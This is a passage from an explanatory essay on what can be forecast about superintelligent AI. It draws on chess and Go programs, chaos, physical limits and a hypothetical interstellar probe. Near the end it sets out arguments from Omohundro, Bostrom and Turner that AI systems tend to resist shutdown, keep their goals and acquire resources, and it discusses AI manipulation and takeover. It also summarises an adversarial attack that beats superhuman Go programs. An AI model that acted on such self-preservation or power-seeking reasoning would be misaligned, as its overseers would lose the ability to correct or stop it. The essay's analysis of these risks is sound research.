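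Suppose that a spectator can guess each of the program's moves with probability one half, which would be a good rate, and that the game lasts 40 moves. She will guess the whole sequence about once in $2^{40}$ attempts, or once in a trillion. Even with a 90% chance of guessing each move, she would get the whole game right only about 1.5% of the time. In the bits used earlier to measure surprise, the spectator who guesses each move with probability one half has at least 40 bits of uncertainty about the moves and roughly 0.03 bits about the winner.

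Yudkowsky and Soares go on to claim that the same holds for AI systems acting in the real world. As these systems get smarter, they argue, it becomes harder to predict their steps but easier to predict that they will reach their goals. But a game against Stockfish meets several conditions that people seldom notice because every such game meets them.

### What the inference needs

In the airport example, Yudkowsky says he must believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. He also takes for granted that the car works and the road is open. More generally, the forecaster must know the agent's goal, and the agent must have a real advantage in the domain and enough freedom to use it.

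A mistake about the goal does more damage as the agent gets more capable. If the friend secretly wants him to miss the flight, knowing the city well makes missing it more certain. Small mistakes about the goal matter too. Volunteers on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, run versions that give odds, meaning that they start the game with some of their own pieces missing. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) explains that these versions often allow an early draw by repetition when the opening has gone well for the human, because they treat every opponent as strong enough to score 50% from that position. Weaker players gladly accept the draw. A spectator who assumed that the program would always play on for a win against a weak opponent would mispredict those games, however well she had judged its strength.

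Greater general ability isn't enough to predict a win unless it extends to the task. In tic-tac-toe, a careful player can always get at least a draw, so a cleverer opponent can't beat them. In chess, the website Chess Bench LLM estimates that the best general-purpose language models play at a rating of around 2,100, which is below master level, though the estimate is rough because it rests on about a dozen games per model. The advantage doesn't have to cover every part of the task, however. The essay on Stockfish argues that people still understand some positions better than Stockfish does, and it beats them anyway.

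A weakness in a seemingly enormous advantage is harder to spot. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to attack KataGo, a leading Go program. These programs beat KataGo in more than 97% of games while it ran at superhuman settings. They won by tricking it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. The underlying weakness remained even after the researchers trained KataGo to defend against the attack.

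Before that work, KataGo's record would have justified a forecast almost as confident as the one about Stockfish. The record was accurate, but it came from games against opponents who were trying to play good Go. A forecaster who relies on a system's past results assumes that what it meets next will resemble what it has met before, and in an unknown environment she doesn't know whether it will. The attackers' moves also show that strangeness is poor evidence of skill. Arbital notes that a program may surprise people merely because it searches where they don't, even if it is less competent overall.

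A strong player most visibly loses its freedom of action when it starts with too few pieces. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games against a version of the chess program Leela, had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess in their life. After several failed attempts and a stalemate, they beat the program when it started without its bishops and knights. With so few pieces, it soon had only a handful of possible moves, and the reader could check each one for danger. The reader had earlier given up after losing several games to a version that lacked only its queen.

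### How strange superhuman play turned out to be

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind revealed AlphaZero, which learned chess in less than a day without studying any human games and then decisively beat Stockfish, at that time the strongest program. Ted Sanders used AlphaZero in *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* to argue that people can foresee a good deal about superintelligence. ("ANI" is artificial narrow intelligence, which is good at one thing, and "AGI" is artificial general intelligence.) He would have bet his life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won a single game.

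Sanders was impressed by how familiar AlphaZero's play looked. It rediscovered openings that people had used for centuries. When researchers examined its neural network, they found quantities that human players also work out, such as who is ahead in pieces, along with many that they couldn't interpret. Experts could usually explain why its move was a reasonable candidate. Human players learned from it to advance the pawns on the edge of the board a little more often and to worry less about giving up pawns, but it revealed no secret way to win. Sanders expected that a superintelligence asked to improve the world's paperclip factories would similarly recommend good equipment, cheap metal and economies of scale, and do what people already do, but more efficiently. He also argued from physical limits, which can support forecasts independently of the chess example.

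Recognising a move is easier than predicting it. Even if an expert could always narrow AlphaZero's next move to three candidates, she would still face about $10^{19}$ possible sequences over 40 moves. Sanders's evidence therefore doesn't make action forecasts much easier, but it is relevant to whether a superintelligence will find options that people would not recognise as options, just as people in the 11th century would not have recognised an air conditioner as a way to cool a room.

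Several people replied that he had chosen too small a world. One pointed out that the best Go programs play openings that experts in 2015 considered bad, including an early invasion of the corner, and that people have since copied them. On this view, tic-tac-toe leaves no room for surprise, chess leaves a little and Go leaves more, so we should expect the physical world to leave a great deal. Another said that AlphaZero found no shortcuts because chess has none, whereas living cells prove that matter allows machinery far beyond an ordinary factory's. Yudkowsky thought chess was much closer to tic-tac-toe than to the physical world. In a richer domain, he said, 21st-century Russia could easily defeat all of 11th-century Earth with tanks, even though both sides are human.

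In a further reply, a commenter questioned the trend, suggesting that extra intelligence might bring diminishing returns sooner in a complicated domain than in a simple one, because so much depends on things that nobody can calculate. The commenter also thought that the tanks accounted for most of the advantage in Yudkowsky's example. It is far from obvious that 200 people who arrived in the 11th century with modern knowledge and nothing else would conquer anything.

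Three board games are weak evidence of a trend, and all three have fixed rules that the players know. But Go is real evidence against the idea that superhuman methods will always look familiar, and Sanders doesn't answer it in the essay. The examples of the tanks and the 200 travellers show a separate disagreement about how long a mind that knows more would take to build what it needs to use that knowledge. The probe's system would be in a position closer to the travellers' than to Russia's, although with better tools.

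### A grandmaster with an extra queen

Sanders also made a prediction that people have since been able to check, at least approximately. He estimated AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points. He estimated that AlphaZero would play at about 1,500 without its queen, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 "should reliably crush" it. The 1,000-point gap is the same as in the calculation above but favors the human, so the grandmaster should score about 0.997 per game.

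Leela Chess Zero copies AlphaZero's design, so its odds versions are the nearest available test. For the first year, volunteers only adjusted the ordinary program to expect weaker play from its opponents. Then they began training networks specifically for odds games. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and another contributor explain that they had Leela play hundreds of thousands of games with pieces missing against networks that imitate human players. During a game, the program looks for moves that people tend to answer badly and assumes that its opponent will keep making human mistakes.

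An ordinary chess program assumes its opponent will reply well, and when it is a queen down, nearly every move loses against good replies. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this approach to choosing at random in rock-paper-scissors, which can't be exploited but also gains nothing from an opponent who plays rock too often.

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, reported many of the results in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a forum thread that Pablo Restrepo started. Others come from the Jerusalem report and from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

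| Leela starts without | Human's time | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 5 min + 3 s | Levy Rozman, international master | Human won 3–2 |
| Queen | 3 min + 2 s | Andrey Belozerov, grandmaster | Leela won 14.5–0.5 |
| Queen | 3 min | Jaan Ehlvest, grandmaster, once world number five | Leela won 3–1 |
| Queen, while the human lacks a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Human won 20–14 |
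| Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | Club players to masters, average rating 2,166 | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |

Sanders's prediction of 1,500 was far too low for fast games. In April 2025, Kaufman estimated that a human needed a rating of about 2,350 to break even against the queenless program in games of about five minutes, and about 2,550 in games with one minute plus one second per move. In the 2026 challenge, Xiong, whose international rating for fast chess is over 2,700, was the only grandmaster or international master to finish ahead at the slower speed, and he had a losing record on his first day.

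These figures probably overstate the program's strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who win easily move on to a harder handicap while the losers keep trying, and that many players copy Leela's quick pace when they should take longer to think. Ehlvest blamed his own defeat on moving too fast. Practice also matters. In the same forum thread, Uri Blass pointed to a player rated 2,340 who had won nine games in a row against the queenless program. But these effects fall far short of explaining a gap of more than 800 points.

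With more time, people do much better. Kaufman, who is 78, says he generally loses to the queenless program in fast games and beats it in slower ones. The tournament in Jerusalem offered prize money and gave each player 90 minutes. From its results, he estimated that the program without a rook plays about 600 points worse against people who have that long to think. If the gap were the same without the queen, which nobody has shown, the program's strength in slow games would be about 1,750, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 would score about 0.99 per game. So Sanders is probably right about a slow game. His rule even seems to overrate the program in slow games. If a rook counts as five pawns, the rule gives the program a rating of 2,500 without a rook, but it performed at 2,321.

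Training made much of the difference. One strong amateur in the thread beat a limited version of Stockfish 10–0 with an extra queen, at one minute a game. He then played the specialised Leela program at five minutes a game, losing four games and drawing one. Sanders had subtracted the value of a queen from a rating, as though skill were fixed. But the specialised program makes up for the missing queen by drawing mistakes out of people, and it does so best when they are in a hurry. A forecaster who wants to say that some disadvantage would be too great even for a superintelligence should therefore ask whether the system faces an opponent who can make mistakes, such as a hurried chess player, or a physical obstacle that can't, such as bedrock when the system has no drill.

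### When the goal is unknown

Without the goal, a forecaster can no longer go straight from great ability to a particular result. She has to average over the goals the agent might have:

$$P(\text{outcome})=\sum_g P(g)\,P(\text{outcome}\mid g).$$

Greater ability pushes each term $P(\text{outcome}\mid g)$ towards 0 or 1 but does not change the weights $P(g)$. If an unfamiliar driver is equally likely to be heading for the airport or the harbour, the passenger can put only a 50% chance on reaching the airport, even if the driver knows the city well.

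Arbital suggests that if an agent's actions have repeatedly led to results that share a short description, that description may be its goal, and one can predict more results of the same kind without predicting its next action. If a driver has ended ten trips at the harbour, by ten different routes, the next trip will probably end there too. The evidence is weaker if all ten passengers had a boat to catch, because a driver who takes people where they ask would have done the same. Someone who finds a huge, well-made alien machine can also guess that its superconducting cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for, but this inference relies instead on efficient power transmission being useful for many goals.

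### The telescope again

The makers of the probe want to forecast that a telescope will be working within fifty years of landing. They know the orders they gave, but training the system on those orders may not have made them its own goal. They expect the system to be better at engineering than they are, but it will arrive knowing little about the planet, so the forecast depends on how fast it can learn. The system must also find enough usable metal within reach, and planning cannot make up for a lack of it.

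Suppose the makers think there is a 90% chance that the system is trying to build the telescope. If it is, they give an 80% chance that the planet and the tools allow one to be built in time. If both hold, they give the system a 90% chance of managing it. Their probability of getting a telescope this way should then be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%. A system certain to manage it would raise that only to 72%. The remaining doubt is about the goal and the planet, so the makers would gain more from better evidence about either than from a cleverer system.

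The contrast between Deep Blue and RandomBlue matters in practice once the first reports arrive. Suppose the system has begun to bury half of its solar panels, which nobody expected. If it is working properly, it probably knows something about the planet that its makers don't, and they should be more hopeful. But cosmic rays may have corrupted its memory, in which case burying the panels is the mistake it appears to be. Suppose the makers had put the chance of such a fault at 5%, and think a faulty system would have a 20% chance of doing something this strange and a sound one a 2% chance. After the report, they should raise their estimate of the chance of a fault to about 34%.

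The chess player doesn't have this difficulty, because she knows who her opponent is. The makers also have to consider that the system may be working perfectly but has a goal other than the telescope. Later reports could help them decide. If a dust storm passes and only the buried panels are undamaged, a random fault becomes a much less likely explanation, but a system with a different goal would also have protected its power supply.

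## Finding limits that hold in every environment

The forecast of a working telescope depended on the system wanting to build one. A limit applies whatever the system wants and however clever it is, because if no system can do something, this one can't either. To find a limit, a forecaster starts from constraints she trusts to hold everywhere, works out what they forbid in the case at hand, and says how sure she is of each step.

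### Light, energy and heat

No message can travel faster than light. If the probe's star is Proxima Centauri, the Sun's nearest neighbour at about 4.24 light years away, the system must wait at least 8.48 years for an answer from Earth. In its first fifty years on the planet, it can complete at most five exchanges in which each question depends on the previous answer, because six would take almost 51 years. But the system could carry a detailed model of its makers and, instead of waiting for their answer, act at once on its best guess of what they would say.

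Because energy is conserved, the system can't use more energy than the total it brought with it and collects on the planet. Suppose it has 100 square metres of solar panels in sunlight that delivers 1,000 watts per square metre. Even perfect panels would supply only 100 kilowatts. Splitting iron oxide, the main ingredient of rust, into iron and oxygen takes about 7 million joules for each kilogram of iron, whichever chemical route the system uses. With that power, it can't make more than about 50 kilograms of iron an hour. The makers can calculate this limit without knowing anything about the system's furnace.

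The system might also find steam underground and use it to run a generator. Physicists who built on Sadi Carnot's work of 1824 showed that an engine running on heat can never turn more than a certain share of that heat into useful work:

$$\text{largest share}=1-\frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}.$$

The maximum share of heat that an engine can turn into work depends on the temperatures of the heat source and of the place where the engine dumps its waste heat, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 400 kelvins and air at 280, the maximum is 30%, which an ingenious design can approach but can't exceed. If a superintelligent system can dump the waste heat into ice at 200 kelvins instead, the limit rises to 50%, so it would gain more from finding a cold place than from improving a good engine.

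Physicists have tested the light-speed limit, the conservation of energy and the limit on heat engines about as thoroughly as anything in science, but each leaves a different kind of doubt. The equations of general relativity allow a bubble of space to outrun light, though it seems to need a kind of negative energy that nobody knows how to produce in the necessary amount. Conservation of energy follows from the laws of physics being the same at all times. Physicists find it hard to define the total energy of an expanding universe, but this difficulty doesn't affect something as small as a furnace. The limit on heat engines is statistical, so a few molecules can break it for an instant, but the chance is negligible for any machine large enough to see. A forecaster could reasonably be more than 99% sure that each limit holds.

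She should be much less sure of the 50 kilograms an hour. That figure also assumes that the panels are the system's only large source of energy and that all the iron within reach is oxide. If there are metallic meteorites on the ground, the system could exceed the limit without violating any physical law. If she gives the first assumption a 90% chance and the second an 80% chance given the first, she should be about 72% confident in the figure.

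### How chaos limits foresight

A system can also face limits on what it can foresee. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could predict the future with certainty. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that no real mind could come close, even with unlimited memory and computing power. It would have to measure the present, and in a chaotic system the small errors in its measurements would grow exponentially.

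Heninger (2023) shows how this happens in a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks of radius $R=2$ centimetres stand $L=5$ centimetres apart, and a ball bounces among them without friction. If the ball arrives a small distance $\delta$ to one side of its expected path, it hits the disk at a point where the angle of the surface differs by at least $\delta/R$, so its direction after the bounce differs by at least twice that. When it reaches the next disk, it is at least $2L\delta/R$ off course, which is five times $\delta$.

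Twelve bounces multiply the error by $5^{12}$, or about 244 million. An error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres, enough to turn a direct hit on a disk into a miss. The forecaster already knows the game's simple rules perfectly, so thinking harder doesn't help.

In general, if an error starts at $\delta_0$ and grows at a rate $\lambda$, then after a time $t$ it is

$$\delta(t)=\delta_0e^{\lambda t}.$$

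If the forecaster can tolerate an error of $\Delta$, her forecast remains useful until

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

This time is her horizon. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds $(\ln 1000)/\lambda$, or about $6.9/\lambda$, to it, however long it was before. In the pinball game, with time counted in bounces, $\lambda$ is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, so each thousandfold improvement adds about four bounces.

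Heninger bases his limit of twelve bounces on the claim that nobody can locate the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, even in principle, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. For something as heavy as a pinball, however, the principle allows much greater precision. With an 80-gram ball and a tenth of a second between bounces, a rough calculation gives $10^{-17}$ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. According to the formula, this extra precision adds only about ten bounces, and vibrating atoms in the disks would probably spoil the forecast sooner. Physics therefore still sets a low limit on how many bounces anyone can predict, though not exactly twelve.

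The physicist Michael Berry made a famous calculation about colliding balls, which people retell with different numbers. According to a passage from Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan* that appears in Anecdote's *The billiard ball example* (2007), computing a billiard ball's ninth impact requires allowing for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and computing the fifty-sixth requires allowing for an electron at the edge of the universe. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what superintelligence could not answer, gives six or seven collisions for the bystander and about fifty for the electron, but the fifty are between gas molecules. Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards* also describes the electron's effect on molecules, and puts it at sixty collisions.

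The retellings differ on how many collisions it takes for a bystander's gravity to ruin the forecast, but a rough calculation shows that a few are enough. The gravity of a 70-kilogram person one metre away would move a ball about two billionths of a metre in a second. If each collision multiplies that error by 10, it reaches about two centimetres, nearly the ball's radius, after seven collisions; if each multiplies it by 30, five are enough. Nobody can shield the ball from gravity, so a better forecaster would have to include the bystander, then the people in the next room, and so on outwards.

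*Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics* (Berry, 2001) applies the same logarithm to Hyperion, a moon of Saturn that tumbles chaotically. Errors about its rotation grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, every 100 days. Berry calculates that if nothing outside disturbed Hyperion's quantum state, quantum effects would calm the tumbling after only 37 years, even though the ratio inside the logarithm is about $10^{58}$. In reality, even the light that falls on Hyperion disturbs it enough to keep the chaos going. Berry therefore considers it misleading to say that chaos amplifies quantum uncertainty. This doesn't make forecasting easier, because a forecaster can't predict all those disturbances either.

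Heninger and Johnson's everyday example is the weather. Simulations predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the past local climate. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that better measurements help even less than the simple formula suggests. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems, so each finer layer of detail adds less forecasting time than the one before, and the total approaches a fixed maximum.

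### Whether long plans stop paying

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman expect, because of these limits, that AI will have a large advantage over people in engineering and a small one, if any, in running a company or a country. They distinguish work that people can judge as soon as it is finished, such as a bridge design, from strategies that people can judge only after years of following them. Forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, until extra intelligence no longer helps and the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

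Some researchers compare two imaginary competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They doubt that the first would have a decisive advantage. A hostile AI system with long-term plans would be in a similar position, because its opponents would have powerful AI tools of their own.

As evidence, they cite Swedish figures that Dal Bó and colleagues compiled from the cognitive tests men took on entering the army. The average score is about 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.

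| Occupation | Average score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 513 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Heads of firms with 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

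Barak and Edelman say that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above the average. The heads of the largest firms average less than one standard deviation above it. Firms pay these people so much that they would presumably hire cleverer people if doing so helped.

The figures are weak support for a claim about superintelligence. Doctors and lawyers score well partly because they had to pass difficult exams to enter their professions, while mayors only have to win votes. Among heads of firms, the average score rises with the size of the firm, which suggests that the ability is of some use in leadership too. The table also doesn't show whether cleverer mayors run their towns better. And it compares only people, so it can't show how a mind far outside the human range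 would do.

Readers of the essay raised other objections. One pointed out that an AI system needs only one elaborate plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such plan fails. Another disputed the line between short-term and long-term work. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, when it was not at all clear that his approach would work. Grigori Perelman later turned the outline into a proof.

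*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that using chaos to set a low ceiling on AI proves too much. If chaos made long-term planning hopeless, it would be hopeless for humans too, yet humans have built canals and flown to the Moon. Anyone who believes in a low ceiling must therefore claim that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that human science will keep advancing. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* imagined an AI system that matched ten trillion unusually clever people working together at a hundred times human speed. It still couldn't forecast next month's weather, but nobody would say it was only slightly better than a human.

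### What chaos leaves predictable

Averages can often be predicted even when details can't. Plus Magazine gives the example of a billiard ball whose position after a while is unpredictable, though you may know what proportion of its time it spends in one part of the table. Similarly, you can predict the temperature of a gas without following its molecules. The probe's makers can't tell the system which day a dust storm will arrive, but after some years of records the system may know that storms come about twice a year and can build for them. Heninger and Johnson accept this for simple chaotic systems, but add that in some others the averages drift unpredictably or depend on starting conditions. If the planet's climate has two stable states, years of records from one may be of little use for predicting the other.

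Some quantities, such as wealth and technology, can keep accumulating for a very long time before they reach any bound. Critics of Barak and Edelman point out that the usual picture of chaos instead describes something that moves within fixed bounds, like a ball on a table, until all trace of its starting point disappears.

The direction of a system's growth, unlike the weather, can be easier to forecast over fifty years than over one. If its industrial capacity typically grows by 10% a year, but luck pushes the yearly figure up or down by around 20%, the capacity has nearly a one-in-three chance of shrinking in any one year. After fifty years it will typically have grown about 117-fold, and the chance that it is smaller than at the start is less than one in a thousand. This is because the growth adds up in proportion to time, while independent yearly fluctuations partly cancel and add up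 only in proportion to the square root of time. A disaster that destroyed everything would invalidate the calculation, because nothing later could cancel it.

Barak and Edelman's side can answer that a simple rule, such as "keep reinvesting", captures most of the predictable part, and that a human can follow it as well as a machine can. That may be true of the rule, but the growth rate also depends on what the planner invents and how well it builds, and a superintelligence should do much better than a human at both.

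The most important reply is that an agent can often steer a system it can't predict. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a high-scoring ramp that brings it back, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the board. He takes this as evidence of a ceiling on skill. Commenters on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the LessWrong copy of his essay, draw the opposite conclusion. One says professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they get tired.

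The arithmetic supports the commenters. Suppose a machine could nudge the ball after every bounce, so that it was never more than 0.1 millimetres off course when it left a disk. The ball would then never be more than 0.5 millimetres off when it reached the next disk, however many times it had bounced. Without nudges, matching that accuracy after 100 bounces would require placing the ball at the start to within about $10^{-73}$ metres. If a correction every $\tau$ seconds reduces the error to at most $\delta_0$, the error never exceeds $\delta_0e^{\lambda\tau}$, which depends on the time between corrections and not on the length of the game.

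Speed, good predictions and strong interventions can partly replace one another, so a system that reacts fast enough can manage with poor forecasts. Engineers already use this tradeoff. As one commenter points out, the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fast and fairly simple controllers hold it in place. A rod balanced on end will stay upright without any forecasting if its base vibrates quickly enough.

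Steering works only while the controller stays in contact, and an opponent who reacts faster can undo it. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate. A sceptical reader answered that ordinary people manipulate each other all the time without predicting much. Another reader said that if a machine had to keep intervening to keep its influence over someone, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to end that influence.

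The makers of the probe can combine the two kinds of limit. Suppose they try to steer some process on the planet from Earth. Their correction arrives 8.48 years after a problem occurs. If errors in that process double every year, they have grown about 360-fold by then. If they double every month, the correction will almost certainly be useless. No amount of intelligence on Earth can fix this, so the system on the planet must do all the quick steering. Barak and Edelman are probably right that elaborate plans full of moves and countermoves will fail in a chaotic world. But a planner that keeps a simple aim and often corrects its course doesn't need such plans, and a system that corrects faster than its rivals has a long-term advantage.

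### When the limit is in the forecaster

People can also mistake their own ignorance for a law. In May 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander tested this in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. He began with a chimpanzee that feels safe from humans at the top of a tree because it can't imagine ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. Some people reply that humans are better placed, since they can at least imagine things they can't build, such as starships. Alexander wondered whether any AI system had yet done something that felt to him the way a helicopter would feel to the chimpanzee.

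Alexander's candidate was o3, a model OpenAI had recently released. The journalist Kelsey Piper had shown it a photograph of a California beach with little in it but sand, surf and a kite, and it had named the right beach. Alexander gave it harder pictures, along with a long set of instructions Piper had written. All but one of the pictures were his own old photographs, which were not online. He removed the hidden data from the files and flipped the images left to right.

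For a featureless plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico, o3 named the right region, though its guess was about 110 miles off. It placed a pile of rocks in Nepal to within a few miles, even though the picture included the flag of a country that Alexander and his friends had made up. It failed to locate a student's room but dated the picture to between 2000 and 2007, and Alexander had taken it around 2005. It was wrong about a close-up of a lawn in Michigan. It guessed that a brown rectangle of river water was the Ganges and listed the correct river, the Mekong, fourth. After Alexander told it the year of the picture, it ranked the Mekong first. It guessed that his old house in Michigan was in Minnesota.

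Six pictures that one person chose can't measure a skill, and the best human players were not far behind. Willison reports in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that o3 narrowly beat the expert Sam Patterson on points over five rounds, although it made the better guess in only two. Alexander thought the pictures in that match were too easy to separate the players and noted that Patterson hadn't used Piper's instructions. He also found it somewhat reassuring that o3 seemed to rely on clues that people can understand, such as vegetation, rock and the colour of the sky. But he wasn't sure whether this was a saner view or whether every surprising feat looks ordinary afterwards.

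The test does show how unreliable it is to look at a picture and feel that it can't contain the answer. To place a photograph within 8 kilometres anywhere on the Earth's land surface, an observer needs about 20 bits of information, or as much as twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions could supply. A photograph holds millions of bits, so nothing in principle forbids it. What matters is how many of those bits depend on the place. If lawns in Michigan and Oregon can produce exactly the same close-up, no mind can tell them apart from that picture, and a better one will only give more accurate odds. Anyone who wants to call the lawn impossible would have to show that the pictures really match. (How much a system can learn from a few observations is a larger question than this.)

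### Telling a law from a failure of imagination

One way to test an argument for a limit is to ask whether it would still hold if someone found a new method. It would if it rests on something every method must use, such as energy, time or information, but not if it only rules out the known methods. The chimpanzee thinks humans can't reach it in the tree because they climb badly and can't jump that high. If it knew some physics, it could reason instead that raising a 70-kilogram person ten metres takes at least 6,900 joules. That limit applies to ladders and helicopters alike, but humans can easily supply that much energy, so the chimpanzee still wouldn't be safe.

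*The Structure of Opacity* makes a similar point about calculations that seem to have no shortcut. Proving that none exists is extremely difficult, so "no shortcut known" usually means only that nobody has found one yet. A forecaster can still give a probability to the claim that no shortcut exists, and should raise it after years of failed attempts by capable people, but she should not treat the claim as a limit as firm as the speed of light.

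Even an argument that passes the test may depend on facts about a particular place, as the iron calculation did. The forecaster should write down every premise, mark it as a law, a local fact or a list of known methods, and be no more confident in the conclusion than that all the premises are true.

| Claim about the probe | What it needs | How sure to be |
|---|---|---|
| No answer from Earth within 8.48 years of a question | The speed of light and the distance to the star | Nearly certain |
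| No more than 50 kilograms of iron an hour | Conservation of energy, no other large power source, and no iron except oxide | About 72%, on the figures above |
| No exact date for a dust storm a year ahead | The rate at which errors grow in the planet's air | Fairly sure, but nobody has measured the rate |
| No telescope unless the system can make glass | A list of the ways people usually make telescopes | Hardly at all |

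The claim about glass fails as soon as someone remembers that Isaac Newton's reflecting telescope had a metal mirror.

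## Inferring which strategies serve most goals in most places

To predict what a particular system will try, a forecaster needs some idea of its goals as well as the limits on what any system can do. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) offers three grounds for a guess. If designers manage to build in a particular goal, the system will pursue that goal. If the system is a detailed copy of a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. Even without knowing the goal, a forecaster may know that certain intermediate aims help with nearly all goals, so a capable system will probably adopt them.

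Bostrom called the idea that some strategies serve most goals in most environments the instrumental convergence thesis. Forecasting from design requires knowing what the makers told the system to do, and forecasting from inheritance requires a system copied from a person. Convergence applies most widely because it requires neither. Bostrom expected it to become more useful as systems get more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

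### Five aims and the reasons for them

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had made a similar argument a few years earlier in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He held that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies they will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined a robot that cares only about chess. It can't play chess while it is off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. It also has reasons to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following the logic.

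Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people in modern societies have good reason to file a tax return, whatever else they want, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. His own list has five aims, each with exceptions.

| Aim | Why it helps with most goals | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | A system that still exists later can act for its goal later | The goal needs no later action, or a copy can carry on |
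| Keeping the same final goal | A future self with a different goal would work for that one | Others will deal only with a system whose goals they can check and trust |
| Thinking better | Better decisions make success likelier | Thinking costs more than it gains, or good advice is cheap |
| Better technology | The same inputs yield more | Development costs too much, or could threaten the system's own stability |
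| More resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any project | Rivals already hold them, or gathering them costs too much |

Even intelligence can stop being useful. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. A system with modest goals, however, can still have reason to seek more resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking its count, as long as this didn't harm anything else it valued. A system that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences, or computers for planning. With self-copying spacecraft, this would take few of the system's resources, since it would need only one successful launch.

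Knowing these aims does not let us predict what a superintelligence will do. Bostrom expected it to pursue them by counterintuitive means, perhaps using physics that nobody has discovered yet.

### A choice with four endings

"Most goals" is a claim about numbers, so we start with a case small enough to count. Suppose a system can either let its makers switch it off, which leads to a single end state, or stay on and bring about whichever it prefers of three others, say a telescope, a mine or a garden. A forecaster who knows nothing about the system's goal might represent her ignorance by drawing a value for each of the four end states independently from the same distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the best one requires staying on is three in four. If staying on gives access to $n$ end states, the chance is $n/(n+1)$, which is 99% for $n =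 99$. This holds for any distribution, provided that ties never happen.

The result does depend on every end getting its value in the same way. Let the draws fall evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that training has added a bonus $b$ to the value the system puts on being off. The chance that staying on is still better is

$$P=(1-b)-\frac{1-b^4}{4}.$$

| How the system's values arise | Chance that staying on is better |
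|---|---|
| Four independent draws | 75% |
| The same, with a bonus of 0.25 for being off | 50% |
| The same, with a bonus of 0.5 for being off | 27% |
| One draw for being off and one that the other three ends share | 50% |
| The system values only being off | 0% |

The fourth row covers a system that can put a telescope at any of three sites but doesn't care which. It has three possible ends, all equivalent under its goal. A forecaster therefore has to know something about how the system got its values to tell which row applies, because counting ends isn't enough.

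### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) avoids choosing a distribution by counting every way of rearranging a given set of values. For example, the values 9, 4, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four ends in 24 ways. The 9 goes to "off" in 6 of these and to one of the other ends in 18, so staying on is best for three quarters of the rearrangements. Any other four different numbers would give the same result.

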